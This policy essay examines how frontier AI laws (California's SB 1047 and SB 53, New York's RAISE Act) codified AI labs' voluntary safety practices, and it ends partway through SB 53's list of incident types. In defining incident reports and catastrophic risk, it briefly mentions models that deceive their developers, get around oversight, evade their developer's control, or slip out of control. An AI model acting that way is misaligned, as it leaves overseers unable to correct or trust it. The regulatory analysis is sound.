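# Using safety-focused labs' own practices as the floor for frontier AI legislation

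## Which safety practices did AI labs already follow before the laws?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York each enacted one in 2025, and lawmakers in Illinois approved another in 2026. The bills' sponsors took many of the requirements from what some AI companies, above all Anthropic, already did by choice. This tactic is appealing because when a leading company voluntarily publishes a safety plan, its competitors struggle to argue that nobody could comply with a law requiring one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had stalled while bills closer to industry practice had passed. Whether the tactic is sound depends first on what the companies were doing and how many of them were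 doing it.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training and adds a revenue test of $500 million a year for "large" developers. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, test results and safeguards. An incident report notifies a government of a problem, such as large-scale misuse of a model or a model deceiving its developers.

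Codification means turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty. A law that does this sets a floor, which is the minimum every covered company must do, though any company may do more. A ceiling limits how much anyone may require. It usually comes from a higher level of government, as when a federal statute bars states from requiring more.

### From one company's policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 19 of that year. The policy was a set of if-then rules. Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, tested its models for them at intervals, and specified the protections it would need before going further. In the version in force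 in September 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed stronger security against theft and stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

That undertaking was softer than many readers assumed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 text had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it. (Anthropic dropped the pause commitment altogether when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.)

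OpenAI adopted its own framework before the end of 2023. Most other companies' frameworks came after a diplomatic push. On May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu among the signatories. Anthropic also signed, and its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, described the company as "a safety-focused organization".

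In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the text gives no one the power to enforce them. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, predicted that the agreement would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and this proved roughly correct.

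The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded the Seoul signatories shortly after the deadline, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, the same number as in a March version. Ten of the twelve were original Seoul signatories. METR's undated running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu.

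The twelve published frameworks differ considerably in their commitments. All of them include safeguards for released models and some accountability provision, but in METR's comparison only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework mostly covers problems such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Requiring companies to have a framework would therefore codify a common practice, but about a third of the published frameworks would fall short of a law that also required firm conditions for halting development.

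### Three meanings of "existing practice"

When a bill's sponsor or a company calls something "existing practice," they may mean what the most careful lab does, what most labs do, or what all labs have promised to do. These often differ a lot, and how much they differ depends on the practice.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The nearest systematic record of company behavior before that date is the summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. It uses evidence collected up to June 24, 2025 on seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek. All except DeepSeek had signed the Seoul commitments.

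| Practice, June 2025 | Most careful lab | Most of the seven labs | All Seoul signatories promised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, since 2023 | Yes, five | Yes, by February 2025 |
| System card with substantive dangerous-capability tests | Anthropic | No, three | Loosely: report capabilities and limitations |
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI, with five outside bodies | No, three, one of them without details | Yes, as "external red-teaming", on no set terms |
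| Public whistleblowing policy | OpenAI | No, one | No |
| Public process for reporting incidents to government | None | None | No |

Publishing a framework is the only practice that passes on all three readings. System cards are common, but they vary widely in length and detail. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 122 pages, OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini to about 32, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about a page to the most serious risks and included no numbers. DeepSeek released R1 with a technical report that contained no safety evaluations, and the index's researchers found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. Google labeled its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" and delayed the detailed technical report until the model family became generally available.

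Page counts are a crude measure, and the long cards also drew criticism. One member of the index's expert panel gave Anthropic the highest score of any firm but had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". The panel complained that companies seldom explained why a given test was relevant to a given risk. Only Anthropic had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that trial had groups of eight to ten participants.

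Outside testing was rarer and came with restrictions. OpenAI gave early versions of o3 and o4-mini to the US and UK government AI testing institutes and to three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR had fifteen days. The evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI made the final decision on what its system card would contain. Anthropic used the same two government institutes and Apollo. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the other four companies reported none. None of the seven had commissioned an independent expert to check its internal safety evaluations, so readers had to trust the companies' results.

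Promises to allow testing before release had already proved unreliable. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for such testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British institute the agreed access. According to CSIS, the US government's testing center had pre-release agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not add Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until 2026.

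The whistleblower protections in SB 53 had little precedent in companies' public practices. OpenAI was the only one of the seven firms to publish its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after press reports exposed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Other firms may well have had decent internal channels, since the index measured only what outsiders could read. Anthropic has since published its policy for staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and posted an updated version in March 2026. The panel also flagged past incidents of retaliation at Google DeepMind and Meta, and the Seoul text doesn't mention whistleblowing.

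### The case of incident reporting

In mid-2025 the labs did several things that resembled incident reporting, which is often listed with frameworks and system cards among their existing practices. OpenAI had been publishing accounts of how it disrupted state-linked hackers and covert influence operations since February 2024, and Google and Anthropic each published one such report in early 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the index's researchers could not establish how the agreement worked in practice. Anthropic had also promised to notify the US government if a model needed protections above the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims to" share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated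 risk.

Companies choose when to publish misuse reports and which cases to cover, whereas a legal duty to report incidents requires them to tell a government about a particular event within a fixed time. Anthropic's promise to notify depended on a model's capabilities, so the theft of a model or a serious failure in use would not by itself have triggered it. The index's reviewers concluded that none of the seven companies had a concrete, public process for notifying governments of critical incidents. The two Chinese firms, however, already had a legal duty under China's 2023 rules to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities.

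Companies had also promised little on incident reporting. At Seoul they agreed only "to work toward information sharing". CSIS lists incident reporting among the measures that appear in most of the legislation it compared, but not necessarily in the Seoul text or the transparency proposal that Anthropic offered to lawmakers in 2025. Companies may have reported incidents to officials privately, which a survey of public documents would miss. But on the public record, no company had an established practice of reporting incidents to Western governments in September 2025. California therefore created a new practice, rather than codifying an existing one, when SB 53 gave developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident.

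Anthropic, whose practices served as the template for legislation, did not follow them perfectly itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported where it had not met the policy's exact requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is, and tests in one domain did not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But because the policy was voluntary, Anthropic was free to change the deadline it had missed, which it could not have done with a deadline set by law.

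### What the graders found

A Future of Life Institute panel grades AI companies' safety practices in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing, on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0. The latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
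| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |

Two companies joined the later edition: Alibaba Cloud, with a D-, and Mistral, which came last with an F. Small changes between editions mean little, because the Future of Life Institute raised the number of indicators from 33 to 37 and changed part of the panel. xAI's fall is too large for those changes to explain, and it came after an intermediate edition in December 2025 in which the institute noted that xAI was sharing more about its risk assessments. The panel is arguably not neutral, since one member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The grading scale is also demanding, and an A in risk assessment requires very high confidence that a company would catch dangerous capabilities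 in time. The order of the companies is therefore probably more reliable than their letter grades.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, examined only the frameworks, but in more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded only the written frameworks, and companies' actual practices may be better or worse. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 panel used SaferAI's analysis of the frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

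Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted, on every criterion, the best commitment that any of the twelve had made. The most careful lab varies by practice. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting the role of an executive risk officer, where the median company scored zero, but it trailed OpenAI on publishing a whistleblowing policy. Legislators who required the best existing version of each practice would be asking for more than any developer has ever committed to at once, even though each version already exists somewhere. If they required only the median, they would be asking for about half of what Anthropic had already put in writing.

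## Does "labs already do this" answer the charge that a bill is unworkable?

Scott Wiener, the state senator from San Francisco who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, defended each by pointing out that the big labs had already agreed to do what it required. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Since Wiener made the same argument both times, comparing the two bills is a good way to test how well it answers the charge that a bill is unworkable.

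### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener proposed writing labs' safety practices into law as early as September 2023, the month Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. His outline bill would have made labs "practice responsible scaling", as his office put it in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. SB 1047 followed in February 2024.

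SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill required developers to adopt a safety protocol, put cybersecurity protections in place and be able to shut the model down completely before they began training. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and they could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would check compliance, and a new state board would issue guidance and set auditing standards. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, its developer could face a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

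In July 2024 Scott Wiener (2024) wrote to two of the bill's loudest critics, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he said the large labs had "already publicly committed to perform this safety testing". He said a law was still necessary because commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". When the bill cleared the legislature, his office quoted him in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* as saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

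The claim that labs already do this was true of the bill's safety protocol and testing requirements, but not of much else in it. The companies had not promised at Seoul to undergo compulsory audits against state standards or to pay a share of their training costs if something went wrong.

Anthropic already had a safety protocol and did not object to a duty to write one, but it did object to what the state could do with that duty. In July 2024 the company said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, it wanted him to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, drop the checks on cloud customers, remove references to perjury, and limit penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. Wiener made many of the changes on August 15. Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway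 between the original and what it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It called the bill "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It still worried about how the state might shape audits, about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and about short deadlines for reporting incidents.

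OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. It said that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government, and that its voluntary commitments to the White House "reinforced our existing practices". It didn't say that it couldn't comply. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the bill asked the labs "to do what they've already committed to doing". This was a fair point, but it didn't answer OpenAI's objection about who should make the rules.

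Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for different reasons, which pointing to the labs' existing practices could not have addressed. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and did not claim that the labs would be unable to comply. Wiener called the objections contradictory, saying they faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

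### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer. The group published the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17, 2025.

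The report did not endorse any bill. Under its principle of "trust but verify," companies would manage risks in their own way but would have to show how they do it and give outsiders some means of checking. The labs know more about their models than anyone else, and the report noted that tobacco companies had once hidden what they knew about smoking. It favored public disclosure of risks and safeguards, third-party evaluation, and incident reporting that was compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It also identified a gap in whistleblower law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

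The report was more useful to the sponsors than repeating that "the labs already agreed", because Newsom had asked for evidence and had chosen the report's experts himself. Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group and one of SB 53's three sponsors, called the report the bill's foundation in its letter of support. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents. The bill does less to "verify" than to "trust" developers, because the legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

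On September 8, 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies that had adopted similar approaches "while vigorously competing at the frontier". It contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

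Alex Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, made much the same case. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers that spent more than $100 million on training to publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores compared the act with New York's cybersecurity rules, which he said had "formalized what responsible companies already do". He also told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", according to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025).

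### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A leading company does X and still competes.
2. So X is feasible.
3. So a legal duty to do X is not unworkable.
4. The duty also stops rivals from gaining an advantage by dropping X.

The initial strength of the argument that labs already do what a bill requires depends on the requirement. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 listed five requirements, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, and said that together they would formalize existing practice. But the examples it gave were its framework and its system cards, and there was no public practice of incident reporting to cite.

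Wiener and Bores often argued from companies' commitments instead of their conduct. A commitment is weaker evidence that a rule is workable, because it shows only that the company expected to be able to keep it or didn't expect anyone to check. Commitments are more useful for exposing inconsistency, since a company that has agreed to similar duties in the EU can't easily call them impossible in New York. In August 2025, after OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and others had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Bores and his Senate co-sponsor Andrew Gounardes said that this refuted the claim that developers could not follow rules like theirs. "This can be done", they wrote in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025).

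If a leading company follows a practice, it is feasible for companies of the same kind. Anthropic limited its claim in this way in 2024 when it wrote "companies like ours". But Anthropic may also benefit commercially from its reputation for safety in a way that a competitor would not. The examples of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft therefore matter more than Anthropic's own, since those companies don't sell themselves mainly on safety. Neither Anthropic nor Bores said how much the practices cost, so the argument for feasibility rests on the companies still being in business and at the frontier.

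The argument is weakest where it assumes that a practice labs can follow would also work as a legal duty. A company decides what its own policy means and can change it, as Anthropic did with its evaluation deadline. Under a law, an attorney general decides whether the company has complied, a court may disagree with both of them, and a mistake can cost money. A lab that tests its models thoroughly might reasonably object to a law that requires testing but is vague about what counts as enough, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2024.

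OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made a related point in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to a 1970 law that requires environmental review of building projects. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) said CEQA had made housing dramatically harder to build because people had not understood its broader effects. The implication is that a modest duty can grow, and no one can tell from labs' current practices how far. The analogy is imperfect because opponents of a building project can use CEQA to sue, whereas the attorney general enforces SB 53's disclosure duties.

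Bores's cybersecurity precedent is better evidence for this step than the labs' voluntary practices because it concerns legal duties. New York imposed security requirements on financial companies in 2017 and extended data security duties to other businesses in 2019. Companies must run a security program, document it and report breaches, and the attorney general has sued companies that did not. Bores wrote that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". But cybersecurity was a much more mature field in 2017 than AI safety is now. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic said that methods of reducing catastrophic AI risk often resembled scientific research problems more than established best practices. A duty to follow best practices is harder to comply with when people disagree about what they are.

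The last step, about rivals, is in tension with the earlier ones. A sponsor argues that X is feasible because a company can do it and still compete, but that a law is necessary because a rival can gain by skipping it. Bores's own example makes that gain look large: Company A spends six months on safety testing, Company B spends three and launches first, and in the next cycle Company A cuts its testing to three months as well. Both claims can be true if companies can do X and still compete today but face growing pressure to drop it. Anthropic said roughly this when it warned that labs "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. If every competitor has to do X, companies still bear the expense of doing it but no longer fall behind rivals that skip it.

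SB 53 may not solve Bores's problem, because it does not say how long or how well a company must test. Company B could publish a framework that provides for three months of testing and still comply with the law. Anthropic had warned Newsom of this a year earlier, saying that with transparency alone "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 therefore holds companies to a common standard for disclosure much more than for safety work. The version of the RAISE Act that passed the legislature went further, because it would have let the attorney general act against a company that released a model posing an unreasonable risk.

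Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies. It agrees with Anthropic that much of the law codifies what major companies "already claim to follow" and so levels the playing field between them. Lehane argued that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from rules that burdened their American rivals. A California requirement can stop OpenAI from gaining an advantage over Anthropic by disclosing less, but it has much less influence over a company such as DeepSeek.

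### Four ways to be unworkable

When opponents called these bills unworkable, they meant at least four things: that compliance was technically impossible, that it would cost smaller companies too much, that nobody could tell what the law required, or that fifty states would each write their own version. Labs' existing practices answer only some of these objections well.

Critics claimed technical impossibility mostly against SB 1047. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said the bill would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers would have to add kill switches and would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. She also said that the standards the bill relied on did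 not yet exist. Wiener (2024) answered her in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that developers only had to take reasonable steps, and that they had to be able to shut down a model only while they possessed it. A federal agency had published draft guidance on testing the month before, and he added that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything.

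The labs' conduct helps answer this charge, because several companies already write safety frameworks and test models for dangerous capabilities, which shows that both are possible. It does not support requiring a guarantee against misuse, because no lab has ever offered one, and Wiener was right to deny that he was asking for it. By 2025, opponents had largely stopped claiming that such bills were unworkable. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, sent a joint letter about SB 53 that the Assembly committee reproduced at length. They did not argue there that publishing a framework or a transparency report was impossible. They came closest to that argument on incident reports, where the sponsors had no lab practice to cite, writing that "all facts may not be known within 15 days".

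Opponents objected most strongly to the cost for smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay outside counsel, and that audits and protocols might look simple to an established company but were "substantial and burdensome requirements from a startup's perspective". Pointing to the leading labs' practices does not answer this objection and, if anything, strengthens it, because those labs are all rich companies.

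Sponsors answered the charge with thresholds instead. Wiener said that SB 1047 did not target anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model. Andreessen Horowitz called that figure "largely meaningless". It argued that AI startups routinely raised more than $100 million, that the bill also reached companies that modified someone else's large model, and that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed limit would catch more companies over time. These were serious points, but the opposition to the RAISE Act was less careful. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called that bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". TheZvi, a blogger who supported the bill, replied in *RTFB* that its spending threshold meant "exactly zero" of the 9,000 would have to do anything.

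SB 53 added the $500 million revenue test. This mattered because, as OpenAI wrote in its summary of its 2025 letter, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI thus comes close to conceding that compliance is feasible for the companies SB 53 regulates most heavily.

The exemption then drew the opposite complaint. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and their ally said SB 53 should also cover small developers of powerful models, and cited DeepSeek. Newsom had said something similar in his veto, and the California Report had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. A revenue threshold protects startups from costs, but it also exempts any small company that builds a dangerous model. Still, it is odd for trade groups to object that regulation leaves out small companies a year after warning that it would crush them.

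Existing practice doesn't resolve legal uncertainty either. SB 1047 originally required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the only guidance on the phrase was that it did not mean certainty. Company officers would also have had to describe the scale of possible harms under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying, and that a wrong prediction is not a lie. In 2025 the trade groups complained that SB 53 exposed companies to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", gave them no grace period to correct mistakes, and protected whistleblowers under a standard open to different interpretations.

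The drafting of SB 53 reduced the uncertainty. A company writes its own framework, so it largely knows what it will have to comply with. The legislature also exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Existing practice made this design possible, because the companies already had documents for the law to refer to. But the uncertainty fell because companies could set their own terms, and a law that set its own standard would bring much of it back.

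The remaining objection is that states will create a patchwork of different laws. OpenAI raised it against both California bills, and in 2025 it said that 1,000 state bills risked slowing innovation without improving safety. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the same complaint while campaigning against Bores. Even Anthropic said in its endorsement of SB 53 that it would have preferred federal rules, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". A company that follows a practice voluntarily may still be unable to cope with several slightly different legal versions of it. For example, the RAISE Act, as it passed the legislature, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days.

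Copying existing practice might still make state laws more consistent, if each state copies the same documents. Lehane acknowledged that the EU code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He concluded that California should treat companies that had signed the code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as complying with state law. Bores and Gounardes took the overlap as proof that their bill was feasible. Both inferences are reasonable, because overlap makes an additional set of rules easier to comply with but also less necessary. California did part of what Lehane wanted by letting its emergency services office recognize equivalent federal standards.

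OpenAI has since become friendlier to state rules. In August 2026 it asked California for more regulation after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On September 9 it endorsed four of the state's AI bills, including one on independent risk assessments (Nair, 2026). By then California, New York and Illinois all had frontier AI laws, so the patchwork of state laws had grown. The timing suggests that OpenAI changed course because of the incidents, not because anyone had persuaded it that compliance was feasible.

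### Did the tactic win votes?

The votes in the legislature provide little evidence that the change of approach explains why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. The vote counts for SB 1047 come from Fortune (2024) and from Wiener's office, including its release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The counts for SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
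|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 49–15 | 59–7 |
| Senate vote on the final text | 29–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

The Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 is the least informative figure, though the most impressive, because it took place on May 28, 2025, three weeks before the final California Report and more than three months before Anthropic's endorsement. The Assembly then amended the bill several times, and the Senate passed the final text by almost exactly the same margin as SB 1047. Support grew in the Assembly, where opposition votes fell by about half, but legislators had also passed SB 1047, the tougher bill.

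In New York, too, a bill did not have to stay close to existing practice to win over legislators. By TheZvi's count, the RAISE Act passed the Assembly 119–22 and the Senate 58–1 with its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its penalties of up to $30 million still in place. In California, only the governor's decision changed.

The opponents also changed. In 2024 they included OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, and Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi in Congress. In September 2025 the Assembly committee listed five opponents of SB 53, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and four groups that would oppose it unless it was amended further. All nine were business or trade associations. Anthropic, a supporter, was the only frontier developer listed on either side. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments,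 and a company can leave the lobbying to its trade association. Still, no frontier lab was publicly arguing that it could not do what SB 53 required.

Newsom's change of mind has other good explanations. SB 53 had no ban on releasing risky models, no compulsory audits and no checks on cloud customers, and it created no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier draft required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to do so. SB 53's higher revenue threshold also removed startups from the argument, and the bill was based on advice that Newsom himself had commissioned. Any of these might have been enough to change his mind, and their effects can't be separated with only two bills to compare.

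But some of these explanations overlap with the tactic. When a sponsor decides to require only what leading labs already do, duties such as compulsory audits are among the first to go. Wiener could argue in 2024 that "labs already do this", but that didn't save SB 1047, because much of the bill went beyond what labs did and the governor objected on other grounds. Using labs' existing practices to decide what to put in the bill probably did help SB 53, mainly by keeping out the provisions that had caused the most trouble.

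## How does a voluntary practice become a legal duty?

California's legislators acknowledged that SB 53 drew on existing industry practice. In the act's opening section, they found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. New York's legislators later copied this finding almost word for word. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

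Some of its duties bind every frontier developer, and others only the large ones, with revenue above $500 million a year.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who must comply | Closest company practice in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Review it yearly and publish reasons for material changes | Large developers | Occasional revisions, at times the companies chose |
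| Publish a report with each new model | All, but only large ones must cover catastrophic risk | System cards |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Anthropic's promise to notify the US government about more dangerous models |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | No public process |
| Protect whistleblowers | All, but only large ones need an anonymous channel | OpenAI's published policy |
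| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All | None, though Anthropic had proposed a similar federal ban |

### The framework and the model report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Twelve companies had already done the writing and publishing by December 2025, but no outsider could make them comply. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

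1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering
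8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. organizing itself internally so that all this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

Labs' existing frameworks covered much of this list. Eight of the twelve also stated conditions for halting development, which SB 53 does not require. A company that includes such a condition anyway must comply with it for as long as it remains in the framework.

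The framework only has to cover "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A framework like Cohere's, which is mainly about discriminatory outputs and insecure code, would not satisfy this duty.

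Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can make material changes without anyone's approval, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Smaller companies need only provide a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework.

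A company that puts this information in a system card meets the duty. Anthropic's cards are far longer than a summary needs to be. Meta's thin card for Llama 4 might also pass, because the act sets no minimum length or level of detail. Matching industry best practice in these reports is "encouraged, but not required". When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.

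Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Reports to the state, whistleblowers and false statements

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Internal use includes using a model for the company's own research before releasing it. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

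For incident reporting the legislature had no company practice to copy, so it wrote its own rules. It defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
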